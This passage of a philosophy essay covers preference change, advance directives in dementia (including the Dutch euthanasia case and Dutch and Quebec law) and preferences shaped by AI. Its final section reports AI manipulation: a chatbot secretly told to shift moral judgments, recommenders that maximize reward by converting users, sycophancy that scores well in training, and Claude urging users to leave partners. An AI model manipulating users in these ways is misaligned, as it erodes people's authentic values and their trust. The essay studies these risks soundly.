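Pettigrew's way of measuring utility avoids part of this conclusion. Someone who can put the utilities of earlier and later selves on a common scale can tell the two injured runners apart, which Mongin said ordinary utility theory could not do. Leaving aside relief from frustration, the sour runner gains nothing by the change, because she thinks less of running but no more of swimming. Under the formula, only the planner gains, because she comes to value her new life more.

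A more enthusiastic kind of adaptation causes more trouble. Suppose a woman's life is worth 5 to her, but would be worth 10 after surgery like Forrester's, which fits her desires to the world. Her present self finds the prospect repellent and rates it at 1. If her present self's preferences get weight w and her later self's get 1 − w, the surgery scores w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 9w. She should therefore have it if w is below 5/9, which includes equal weights.

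She can refuse if she weights each self by how close its values are to her own, because the contented patient would share so few of them. As Burri explains, such weights keep people from dropping their values as soon as some other set would be better satisfied. But they give less protection against small adaptations. A worker who stops minding one unfair deduction from his pay is still very close to his earlier self, so the later self keeps nearly full weight. He could accept a hundred such changes one at a time and end up with values he would have refused to adopt all at once. The formula also takes no account of why his options were so poor.

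The same problem affects policies that change what people want. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend "nudges", which steer people towards an option without removing the others, provided they leave people better off "as judged by themselves". In a later paper on nudging, Pettigrew discusses Paul and Sunstein's objection that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. He uses his own theory to build a replacement test, in which the judgment of the person's earlier self can count too.

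### Bykvist and Briggs on prudence

Philosophers were asking what prudence requires of people who change well before Pettigrew's book. Bricker (1980) applied prudence mainly to whole lives. In his view, the most prudent life is the one in which a person best coordinates and satisfies their past, present and future desires. He admitted that using this theory to make a decision would require extraordinary knowledge of one's own life, including how it might have gone.

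In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) argues that what a person prudently ought to do does not depend on how he would feel about a life if he did not lead it. In one of his examples, a man will prefer being married whether he marries or not, but he will hate his life if he marries and love it if he stays single. With invented numbers, he would rate marriage at −5 and single life at −8 if he married, and marriage at 10 and single life at 8 if he stayed single.

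Bykvist thinks he should obviously stay single, even though both later selves rank marriage first. The single man's 10 for marriage is his rating of a life he isn't leading, and if he marries, he will rate his married life at −5. Pettigrew's formula also counts only what the selves in each state think of that state, so it agrees with Bykvist here if the later self has all the weight.

Someone who thinks that rankings determine what is better for a person will resist this, because every later ranking favours marriage. Bykvist argues elsewhere that we risk incoherence if we hold both that preferences determine what is better for people and that desires determine what is good for them. The married life would then be better for this man than the single one, even though the married life would be bad for him and the single life good.

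In a 2015 proposal described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher R. A. Briggs also ranks a person's actual preferences above those she would have had in a life she doesn't lead. But Briggs doesn't rank her present preferences above her future ones. This removes the bias towards staying the same that troubled Burri in Fernanda's case. Her charitable wishes in retirement would count as much as her present wish for portraits.

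It also removes the woman's main defence against the surgery. Her later self would have felt horrified if she had stayed as she was, but that opinion doesn't count because it comes from a life she wouldn't be leading. Only her present self is left to object. If every year of her life had equal weight, and she had one year left as she is and thirty as a contented patient, w would be 1/31 and the surgery would score about 9.7 against 5. She would need a reason to refuse it that doesn't depend on how any of her selves feels, such as Forrester's view that a satisfied desire counts for little if its object isn't worth wanting.

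## Advance directives and the authority of the earlier self

As a medical student, Andrew Firlik got to know Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She was reading the pages of a mystery novel, apparently in no particular order, and did not seem to remember people's names. Firlik had expected such a life to be sad, but he came to think she was one of the happiest people he had known.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with dementia, in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Suppose that years earlier, while competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. Now she has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Pettigrew's weighted sum over selves requires a present self to do the weighing. Margo cannot do that, so someone else has to decide whether to follow the document.

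The usual legal approach favors the advance directive, as Agnieszka Jaworska explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*. If a patient left instructions, her surrogate should follow them. If she didn't, the surrogate should try to work out what she would have chosen. If the surrogate knows too little about her values to do that, the surrogate should ask what would be best for a reasonable person in her condition. Jaworska points out that this approach best suits patients who have permanently lost consciousness, because they have no present interests that could conflict with their earlier wishes. Margo, however, seems to have a strong interest in going on as she is.

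### Dworkin's argument

Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of interest. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as enjoying music or not being bored. Critical interests concern what a person thinks makes her life good, such as bringing up her children well. People often give up the first for the second. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* gives the examples of parents who go without sleep and athletes who put up with pain. Applied to Margo, the argument runs:

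1. The interests that a person has autonomously defined for herself are her most important ones.
2. These include critical interests in how her life goes as a whole, and other people can serve or damage them even when she no longer knows or cares.
3. Margo can no longer form critical interests, but she is still the same person, so the ones she formed earlier are still hers.
4. She judged, while competent, that living on with dementia would damage them.
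5. So it is better for her if her doctors follow the directive, even though she enjoys her life.

Dworkin supports the second premise with the example of a sailor who cared about preserving his beautiful wooden boat. After he dies, it still makes sense for someone to look after the boat for his sake. Experiential interests do not last in this way. For example, nobody would give an elderly woman dolls just because she liked them when she was six.

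Dworkin also appeals to precedent autonomy, the authority of a person's earlier competent decisions once she can no longer decide. For Dworkin, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own values, even when they choose badly. An article from the Prindle Institute calls this the integrity view. If autonomy mattered only because people usually know what is good for them, a decision made years before the dementia would carry little weight. On the integrity view, a patient with severe dementia has lost the capacity that a right to autonomy protects, so her present wishes cannot override her directive.

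Dworkin gives priority to an advance directive only when the patient has lost the general ability to act from "genuine preference or character or conviction or a sense of self." Losing the ability to make one complicated medical decision is not enough, because a patient who cannot compare two cancer treatments may still be able to decide how to spend her day.

### What matters to Margo now

In 1986, Rebecca Dresser had already objected to this way of deciding. She argued that a decision about treatment can affect only the patient's present and future. If Margo's past interests went unfulfilled, that is unfortunate, but nobody can change it now. Her doctors should therefore consider what would be good for the woman in front of them.

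The example of the sailor's boat is a good answer to the claim that past interests can no longer matter, but it is less helpful in showing that they should override present ones. Looking after the boat does the dead sailor no harm, whereas following Margo's directive would deprive her of a life she enjoys.

Another objection to following Margo's directive is that, if Paul is right about experiences that people cannot imagine, she could not have known when she signed it what having dementia would be like. She may have pictured herself grieving for her lost intellect, when in fact she no longer misses it. Dworkin could reply that her directive need not have rested on a prediction of misery. She might have written, "Do not treat me even if I seem happy," because she found the prospect of being happy in that condition degrading. In that case, she would not have been mistaken about what most troubles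 her doctors, which is that she seems happy.

Seana Shiffrin thinks Dworkin's account of autonomy is too demanding. On her view, autonomy matters partly because it lets people control their experience through their own choices. Margo can still do this, for example by choosing to listen to music, and others should protect her ability to do so. A defender of Dworkin can accept that these choices matter and still give more weight to decisions that express a person's values.

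Jaworska argues that many patients with Alzheimer's disease still have values. Dworkin's definition of autonomy combines the ability to value things with the ability to act on those values in a complicated world, and the disease often destroys the second ability first. A woman in the middle stages might still care deeply about her family or believe in helping others, but forget what she set out to do before she can do it. Suppose she signed a directive because she once valued independence above everything else. If she now cares most about her family, Jaworska thinks her present values should guide her treatment. Other people can supply the memory and planning she lacks.

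So Margo's doctors should find out whether anything still matters to her in this way, as well as whether she enjoys her days. Jaworska would set the directive aside if Margo is attached to a friend and sees the friendship as worth having, but Jaworska's argument about values gives no reason to do so if Margo has only passing pleasures.

Jaworska goes further in unpublished work that she describes in the encyclopedia. She argues that even a patient who has lost the capacities of a person can have an interest in survival that outweighs what the earlier person wanted. The earlier Margo had a serious interest in the shape of her life, but a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to a life that has otherwise gone well, while the present Margo would lose everything by dying. This argument directly challenges Dworkin's ranking of interests. It is persuasive if the directive expressed a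 mild preference for a tidy ending, but harder to accept if avoiding a final few years of dementia was one of the things Margo cared about most.

### Whether the directive binds someone else

In his third premise, Dworkin assumes that Margo is still the woman who signed the directive. On an influential theory of personal identity, someone survives only as long as there is enough psychological continuity between her earlier and later states. Dresser uses this theory to argue that severe dementia may leave a new individual in the same body. The directive would then be one woman's instruction to let another die, and nobody has the right to give such an instruction.

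The philosopher David DeGrazia answers that human beings may not essentially be persons, meaning beings with complex mental capacities. If we are essentially simpler conscious minds, Margo could lose those capacities and still exist, just as an athlete can stop being an athlete without dying. This answer shows that losing personhood need not end a life, but on the psychological theory a sufficiently drastic change still would.

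Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue that the directive might be valid even then. They accept that one person cannot take control of another person's life. But they think that if the later individual is not a person, the earlier one has something like a property right over her, much as people can decide what happens to their bodies after death. The comparison is hard to accept because Margo, unlike a corpse, has feelings and enjoys her days.

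The identity objection also has awkward consequences outside medicine. If the woman who signed has ceased to exist, her savings presumably belong to her heirs, and her husband is a widower. Few people who want to ignore the directive would also stop using her savings to pay for her care. These consequences are a good reason not to base Margo's treatment on the theory of identity, though they do not refute it.

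Jeff McMahan offers a version of the objection in which Margo remains the same individual. He thinks people's special concern for their own future should weaken as their psychological connections to it weaken. The earlier Margo should therefore have cared only slightly, for her own sake, about what would happen to the later one. McMahan nevertheless sides with the directive, because the earlier self was rational and autonomous and lived the longer and more substantial part of the life. *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that this is inconsistent. If the two selves are so weakly connected, the earlier one should also have little authority over the later one.

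McMahan can reply that he compares both the importance of their interests and the connections between them. But he also assumes that a severely demented patient has no strong interest in staying alive, and someone who has watched Margo enjoy her days may reasonably doubt this.

### A nobleman and a patient

People sometimes try to bind a later self who will be able to object. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to let him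 revoke the document.

His wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that her middle-aged husband can't release her from it. But thinking of them as two people also undermines the young man's authority, because it is unclear what right he had to give away another man's land.

Suppose the story were reversed, so that a greedy young man makes his wife promise never to let him give his land away, and in middle age he becomes a socialist. Many people who think the first wife should keep her promise would hesitate to say the same of the second. If so, their judgment about the first wife rests partly on sympathy for the peasants, and the young man's authority over his later self explains less of it than it first seemed to.

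Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder has had four manic episodes. Each time she felt wonderful, refused medication and ran up debts that took years to repay. While well, she signs an agreement that doctors should treat her during the next episode even if she refuses. This is a psychiatric "Ulysses contract", named after Homer's hero, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, and told them to ignore him if he begged to be untied. Dutch mental health law recognizes such contracts.

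| | The Russian | The Ulysses contract | Margo's directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the later self competent? | Yes | Often not, but she should recover | No, and she won't recover |
| How well could the earlier self foresee the situation? | He expected to change his mind, but not what his reasons would be | Well, from four earlier episodes | Poorly, since she had never had dementia |
| Can anyone undo the result? | Not easily, once the peasants own the land | Largely, because treatment ends and she can cancel the agreement | No |
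| Whose life does it affect? | His, his wife's and the peasants' | Mainly hers | Mainly hers |

The woman with bipolar disorder has the best claim to bind her later self. She knows what she will say during an episode and why, and her values after she recovers will probably be the ones she had when she signed. If she regrets the agreement once she has recovered, she can revoke it. Her approval after treatment is also better evidence than Beth's approval of her new devotion to philosophy, because the treatment restores values she already had.

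The case for enforcing her directive is weaker early in an episode, which may be the best time to treat her, because she may still be competent. If she understands her situation and has new reasons for refusing, she is more like the middle-aged Russian than like someone who is severely manic. Her doctors then need a better reason to force treatment on her than her earlier consent.

The Russian's later self is competent, which is a strong reason to let him change his mind. The peasants' interests might still justify holding him to his plan, especially if they have already given up other work because of it. But then he would be bound by what he owes them, as he would be if he had never changed.

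Margo's directive lies between the other two. No competent later self disagrees with her, and the decision is about her own life, so her earlier wishes deserve considerable weight. But she had no experience of dementia when she wrote the directive, and a mistake would be fatal. When a decision is irreversible, people usually have a reason to wait until someone is better placed to make it. Waiting will not make Margo competent again, although it may show whether she stays happy.

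### The Dutch case

In 2016 a nursing-home doctor in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia, relying on her written request. Buijsen (2022) describes the case in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*. The woman was determined to avoid the fate of her mother, who had spent years in a nursing home with dementia. Soon after her own diagnosis, she wrote a directive asking for euthanasia while she was "still somewhat competent" but could no longer live at home with her husband. In January 2015 she changed it to ask for euthanasia "when I consider the time right", and added that it should happen at her request.

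By the time she moved into the nursing home, she could no longer make a competent request. The Dutch health ministry described what followed in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport, *Geestelijke gezondheidszorg*, 2020). She regularly said she wanted to die, but at other times she said that euthanasia was going too far and that she did not want to die yet. The doctor observed her over a long period and talked to her family and the nurses. Two independent doctors agreed that the case met the legal requirements.

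Pans (2022), in slides for a conference workshop, quotes a note from the patient's medical file that shows how hard her words were to interpret. When asked whether she minded having dementia, she did not recognize the word and said her memory had been bad but was luckily better now. When asked whether she would rather be dead, she said she would if she became ill, but not yet.

She may therefore have kept her old view about illness without knowing that she was ill. If that view was a genuine value, Jaworska's suggestion that others should help patients apply their values might even support the directive. But "not yet" may simply have meant that she wanted to go on living. In another conversation recorded in the file, she said several times that she did not want to die.

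The doctor put a sedative in the woman's coffee without telling her. The woman pulled back when the doctor inserted the drip, and tried to sit up while the doctor was injecting the drugs. Her family held her down and the doctor finished.

A review committee found that the directive was too unclear to justify euthanasia, and that the doctor should have stopped when the patient reacted. A disciplinary board reprimanded the doctor, and an appeal board reduced this to a warning. The criminal court in The Hague disagreed with them about the directive, holding that it would have been pointless if the woman had wanted euthanasia only when she could ask for it herself. The court also held that the doctor had no duty to check the present wishes of a patient who could no longer form a relevant wish, and it discharged the doctor.

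The procurator general of the Supreme Court of the Netherlands, an independent legal officer, then brought both the criminal and the disciplinary case before the Court so that it could clarify the law. The Court explained in *Procurator General of the Supreme Court brings appeal in cassation* (2019) that its judgment would have no legal consequences for the doctor.

On 21 April 2020 the Court upheld the criminal court's decision and set aside the disciplinary one. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2020) gave these reasons in its English summary of the criminal judgment:

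- A competent person can ask in writing for euthanasia at a time when she can no longer express her will, and advanced dementia can be the cause.
- The request must specifically cover that situation, but doctors may interpret it in light of other evidence of what she meant.
- Doctors cannot act on the request if her behaviour or words show that her actual condition is not the one she had in mind.
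- She must be suffering unbearably, with no prospect of improvement. Advanced dementia can itself cause such suffering, even without another illness.
- Doctors may give a sedative beforehand if the patient might react unpredictably.

Like Dworkin, the Court lets the earlier self make a request that the later self does not have to confirm, but unlike him, it also requires that the later self be suffering. A patient's past fear of dementia is not enough, even if she still has critical interests in avoiding it.

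Buijsen criticizes the Dutch Court for relying on parliamentary history without mentioning fundamental rights. The European Convention on Human Rights protects both life and private life, and the European Court of Human Rights requires states to protect people who cannot decide freely and with full understanding. Buijsen allows that the Dutch Court may have found the best reading of the law, but thinks it has not shown this. He also reports that the doctor said she would have gone ahead even if her patient had said she did not want euthanasia. Taken literally, this means the doctor would have ignored statements that might show that a patient's condition is not the one she had in mind.

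### Current law in the Netherlands and Quebec

The Dutch regional review committees (RTE) check every reported case of euthanasia. Under their *EuthanasieCode* (2026), in effect since January, the force of a patient's objection depends on whether she can still form a will about euthanasia. While she can, her objection can withdraw her advance directive. Afterward it cannot, but clear statements or consistent behaviour can show that she is not in the situation she described or is not suffering unbearably, and in either case the doctor must not proceed. A patient who can no longer withdraw her directive can therefore still, in effect, prevent its use.

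The doctor must try to communicate with her but does not have to ask whether she now wants to live or die. Even if she has reached the state she described, the doctor must also find that she is actually suffering unbearably, either from a physical illness or, judging by her consistent behaviour, from the dementia itself. A directive has no expiry date, though an old one is more open to doubt. No doctor has to carry out a directive, even if the case meets every requirement.

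Such cases are rare. According to the RTE's *Jaarverslag 2025*, the committees received 10,341 reports of euthanasia that year. Of these, 499 concerned people with dementia, 492 of whom were still competent to make the request. The committees judged eleven cases that year in which a written directive replaced the patient's spoken request, including four reported in 2024.

Quebec began to accept advance requests for medical assistance in dying on 30 October 2024. Under the province's Act respecting end-of-life care, a competent adult with a serious and incurable illness that will take away her capacity to consent can make an advance request with the help of a doctor or a specialized nurse practitioner. She must describe the symptoms that should count as her consent. Later, two professionals must confirm that she regularly shows those symptoms and appears to be suffering unbearably. They must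 also respect any refusal she expresses, even though she is no longer competent.

Quebec's law went further than federal law. When it took effect, the federal Criminal Code still required consent at the time of death, except for some people whose death was reasonably foreseeable and who had arranged a date. Quebec's prosecutors therefore announced that they would not charge doctors who followed the provincial rules.

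A patient as contented as Margo could not have euthanasia under either law, even if she had written that her happiness should make no difference. But Margo's directive only refused treatment. Dutch doctors must normally follow a written refusal of treatment that a patient made while competent, unless they have good reasons not to. Whether Margo gets antibiotics could therefore depend on whether her doctor counts her present happiness as such a reason.

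## Preferences that an AI has helped produce

Software can change what people care about, as parents, employers and illnesses do. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Nora Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts, until he loves the music as much as the friend who took him. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no view about jazz, but a recommender system (software that picks what a user sees next) keeps showing them videos about its joys. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed with jazz, goes to concerts and reads books about it.

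All three love the same music, so Ammann distinguishes them by how they came to love it. She calls a value change legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whatever the new values are. She proposes judging this by how far the person determined the process and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel acted on what Callard calls a proleptic reason and could have given up on any evening. Elsa may have gone to the first meetings freely, but the cult's methods then undermined her control over what happened to her. Ammann places Finley in between. Nobody coerced Finley as the cult coerced Elsa, but Finley never set out to like jazz, the company's income partly determined what the system showed, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use.

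Ammann offers this as a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education, where it is likely to work poorly because a small child determines very little. It also fits badly with changes that nobody can stop halfway. A new mother can't slow or redirect her growing love for her baby, yet few people would call that love illegitimate. Being able to stop also protects people less as they change. Finley could delete the app at any time, but by the third week no longer wants to, just as Helen, the teacher who became a trader, no longer wanted her old job. It matters more whether stopping was easy in the first few days, when Finley might still have had a reason to stop.

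### Preventing a good change

Ammann thinks a company that avoids manufacturing tastes by showing people only what they already like can still wrong them. A society that systematically kept people from new pursuits would restrict their freedom to shape their own lives, and people who have often been mistaken about what matters need room to change their minds. She imagines George, who asks an AI assistant to suggest a hobby. If the assistant optimizes for the values he already has, he may never come across a hobby he would have grown to love.

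Ammann borrows the idea of "value collapse" from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. When a school measures learning by grades, students and teachers attend to what grades capture and stop noticing curiosity or wisdom, so they are less likely to discover that the grades left something out. She expects AI systems that optimize for a stated value to make this worse. Someone reading job applications may learn from an unusual candidate what the firm needs, but software that scores fixed criteria will pass over that candidate. George can still hear about pottery from a neighbour, so not every unimaginative suggestion wrongs him, but leaving people as they are is not necessarily the safe choice.

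### Testing Finley's taste for jazz

Finley's taste for jazz passes Colburn's test for covert influence. Finley can learn that software chose the videos and still love jazz for the improvisation, because the videos only introduced the music. The taste would fail the test if the system had shown Finley invented posts in which friends raved about jazz. After discovering that the posts were fake, Finley would have to find other reasons for the taste or disown it.

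According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts often define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. They contrast it with honest, rational persuasion, though researchers disagree about how to tell the two apart. Finley's case is a problem for this definition because hardly any user fully understands why a particular video appeared, so nearly every recommendation made for profit would count as manipulation.

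Finley's love of jazz passes Frankfurt's endorsement test because Finley is glad to have it. But if Finley is still watching at two in the morning and wishes they could stop, the desire for one more video fails. A design that starts the next video automatically could make stopping harder without changing how Finley feels about loving jazz.

The history looks acceptable as well. Finley would probably not have resisted a growing interest in jazz if they had noticed it, so the taste passes Christman's test. The videos presumably gave Finley something to listen to and think about, and unlike Beth's brainwashers, the system didn't erase any earlier values. The history would be less acceptable if the system had detected when Finley was exhausted or lonely and shown the videos then, because Finley would have been least able to reflect at those times. For Enoch, it would also matter whether the company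 wronged Finley, perhaps by reading private messages, and whether that wrong shaped the taste.

A taste for jazz raises no problem for tests that judge a preference by its content, but the same software might produce a preference that does if it showed different videos. If months of clips about submissive wives had led a woman to want to obey her husband, Stoljar would deny that her preference was autonomous. Benson would worry about a user who no longer trusted herself to choose an evening's entertainment without the app. Oshana would worry about a user who could reach her friends, bank and employer only through a single company.

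### The parity argument

Since Finley's preference does fairly well on every test, someone might conclude that AI needs no special treatment:

1. Other people and culture have always shaped what people prefer.
2. Preferences with such origins usually still carry authority.
3. An AI system is one more influence of this kind.
4. So preferences that an AI system has helped produce usually carry authority too.

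The example of the Lisbon poet who prefers to write in Portuguese supports the first two premises. Critics of the third premise have to find something AI systems do that familiar influences don't.

One possible problem is that a recommender is optimized towards someone else's goal, such as keeping people watching. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy model to show how a recommender can go wrong without anybody planning it. In the model, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his initial preferences but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100. Three in a row score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes the sum of his satisfaction at each moment will convert him.

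Advertisers also pursue their own goals, so this feature doesn't distinguish AI from advertising. It does distinguish AI from most upbringing, but Amy's parents made her practise tennis because they hoped to get rich, and her adult love of the game still counts. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper about robots that adapt to their users, argues that influence becomes manipulation when the designer's objectives displace the user's reflective interests. That is a good criticism of Amy's parents, but it isn't a reason to ignore what Amy wants now.

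Concealment is another candidate. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings, and four with one that avoided moral topics. When the first chatbot argued for leniency, ratings on the nine-point scale fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and were 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the other four acts did not change significantly.

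The chatbot pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, unless they were already at the midpoint. Extreme ratings also tend to drift that way by chance, but the researchers report that further analyses rule this out. Their evidence that participants were unaware of the influence is weaker. They infer this because participants found both chatbots equally likable and convincing, but someone can notice that a friend is trying to persuade them and like the friend no less.

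The experiment also had no human persuader. Teng and colleagues suggest that AI influence may last longer than human influence, because earlier studies found that conformity to other people faded within about three days. But conforming to a group is different from discussing a case with someone, so this comparison does not refute the parity argument. Other kinds of influence are often concealed too, as in product placement or a parent's unexplained disapproval. Disclosure may not help either, since the researchers cite a study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes even after a warning.

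Personal contact better distinguishes chatbots from advertising. A chatbot can respond to a user's own worries every day, which a billboard can't do, and *Responsible Personalisation* warns that personalised influence can accumulate over long periods of use. Parents have even more of this kind of access to their children, but the children usually also meet teachers and friends with other ideas. If the friends all consult the same few systems, they are less able to correct one another.

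The most important difference may be that an AI can influence the standards people use to judge their own preferences. An advertisement can make someone want a saxophone, but she can still ask herself whether she needs one. If she asks a chatbot instead, it may supply both the answer and the idea of a good life behind it. Upbringing also shapes these standards, but parents' influence normally weakens as a child grows up, and few parents earn money from giving advice, as a chatbot's provider may.

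So each feature has a precedent, and the parity argument succeeds for Finley, whose taste came from something much like a persistent radio station. The argument is weaker for a system that combines these features. Advertisers have their own goals but little access to people's reflection, while parents have that access but usually care about the child. A commercial assistant could have an advertiser's goals and a parent's access. Parity also means that anyone who distrusts a preference that advertising or an unjust upbringing produced should distrust one that software produced in the same way.

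### One and a half million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this kind of influence in 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are inauthentic, or her actions don't fit her values.

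A value judgment is inauthentic, in their sense, if it doesn't reflect the person's own values, the lasting principles by which she judges many situations. In their example, someone who thinks a forest matters is deciding whether to support a development that would clear it. While talking to an AI assistant, she is unknowingly pressured to accept that economic needs should come first. She has the facts right but has lost touch with what matters to her. If the conversation also changed her principles, her new judgment would fit the new ones, and the definition doesn't settle which set to use. Helen's change of values raised the same problem for endorsement tests.

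Transcripts rarely reveal a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for distortion, such as a user repeatedly asking Claude to decide who was right in a quarrel. Claude models rated the conversations, and on a test set over 95 per cent of their ratings came within one level of a human's. This is a lenient measure of agreement, because the scale had only four levels. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). Severe potential for distorted value judgments was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1 per cent of those about software. In some of the relationship conversations, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them.

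The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, and found them for beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and for actions in 0.018 per cent (roughly 270 conversations). Some users regretted sending lovers, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted, and one phrase they used was "it wasn't me". These users still held their old values, rather than new ones acquired from the software, and disowned the messages on the basis of those values.

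Sharma and colleagues detected no actual distortion of value judgments in the 1.5 million conversations. This isn't strong evidence that none occurred, because their method depends on people recognizing the harm and saying so in the same conversation. A user who had fully absorbed Claude's view of her marriage would not recognize any harm to report.

They also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. The share of approving ratings was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and also for those where users had apparently adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where there were signs of distorted value judgments or actions, which is unsurprising because those signs often included expressions of regret.

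A user's approval of a preference doesn't settle whether it has authority. She may approve because Claude helped her see her situation clearly, because it flattered her, or because it had already changed the standard she was judging by. Some people also have good reasons to let someone else decide. Regret doesn't settle the question either. A man whose message made his girlfriend block him may call it inauthentic only because it failed, and might have called the same words heartfelt if she had come back. Approval or regret is better evidence if it lasts after the person has talked to people who disagree with the software, as Beth's approval of her new values did.

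Training systems on approval causes a further problem. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes flattering users as a way for models to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which answers people would prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and generated up to 32 answers to each. Picking the answer that the preference model rated highest barely changed the share of disempowering answers. Training on such scores might therefore not encourage disempowering answers, but developers can't rely on it to remove them.

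### Judging a change by where it ends

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose standards for the whole course of a person's changing preferences. Their system would try to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within several constraints. One constraint, reflective endorsement, requires that her dissatisfaction with how things went, judged by the preferences she has at the end, stay below a set limit. This allows experiences that feel unpleasant at the time but that people later affirm, as Daniel might affirm his first dull evenings of jazz.

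On its own, the requirement would allow too much. Carroll and colleagues say that judging by final preferences gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he will score his conversion at +100, so by that standard converting him is the best policy even if the system acts only once. Judging by initial preferences would protect Bob, but a therapy chatbot that did this might go on encouraging the unhealthy habits of thought a patient arrived with.

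Kanwal and Tran therefore add other constraints. The system should not create lasting conflict between someone's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. It should not make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. The rule about beliefs would protect Bob if the theories are false, but not Helen, who learned nothing false at the trading firm. The rule about conflict wouldn't protect her either, because by her third year her wants and values no longer conflicted.

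Limits on the amount of influence might catch a case like hers. The system must compare the person's expected preferences with those she would have had under some baseline, and keep both the gap at each moment and the total of the gaps within set limits. Suppose Finley would have rated jazz 10 out of 100 every week without the recommender, but with it rates jazz 20, 40, 50 and 50 over four weeks. The weekly gaps are 10, 30, 40 and 40, which add up to 120. If the limit on the total is 100, the system exceeds it in the fourth week, even though Finley's taste did not change that week. The total counts the same change again every week it lasts, so an assistant that gave Daniel a lifelong love of jazz would eventually exceed almost any limit. Limiting how far preferences move from one week to the next would avoid this, but would allow a slow drift like Helen's.

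The result also depends on the choice of baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for educational software it might be what a human tutor would have done. They admit that a baseline of no intervention works badly for people whose existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination, and they don't say what the limits should be. Somebody has to choose those numbers, which raises the same disagreements about acceptable change.

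Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Their most careful proposal allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Since Bob's two sets of preferences disagree completely, the system must do nothing. This is right for Bob, but the same rule could forbid helping Daniel if the Daniel who slept through the concert would rather have stayed as he was.

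### Norms for a role

When a friend's or pupil's preferences are changing, people help without calculating which of that person's selves to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that AI systems should similarly follow the standards appropriate to their role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant would not assume that it knows what someone wants or pretend to know the answer to a hard choice. It would let the person's values change through exploration, reflection or even drift, without manipulating or restricting them, and would refuse to help the person harm others.

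Whether it seems acceptable to change someone's preferences can depend on the influencer's role as well as on the size of the change. A music teacher can reasonably spend years changing a pupil's taste, because that is what the pupil came for. A bank that used its app to change its customers' taste would be overstepping, even if the change were small. A recommender's role is less clear, since Finley may regard it as a kind of librarian and the company may regard it as a salesman.

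The proposal still needs an account of legitimacy, since a good assistant permits only "normatively acceptable" kinds of change, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues refer to Ammann for what those are. Negotiating the standards is also difficult. *Full-Stack Alignment* points out that people asked for their values often reply with political slogans, which may express group loyalty more than anything they personally care about. If AI systems come to influence what people say in these negotiations, they will also influence the standards meant to govern AI. Still, a role gives designers something to aim at before anyone has a full theory of legitimate change, much as doctors worked under professional rules long before philosophers agreed about autonomy.

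### What the company may do with the preference

Suppose Finley wants to spend their savings on a trip to the New Orleans jazz festival. Finley's sister may think it unwise, but she has no right to stop them, and the fact that a recommender prompted the preference hardly changes that. Whether the company behind the recommender may rely on the same preference is a separate question. This distinction is an inference from the cases, and none of the works on AI discussed here argues for it directly. It follows Beth's case, in which other people may have to respect a preference that the dean can't treat as permission.

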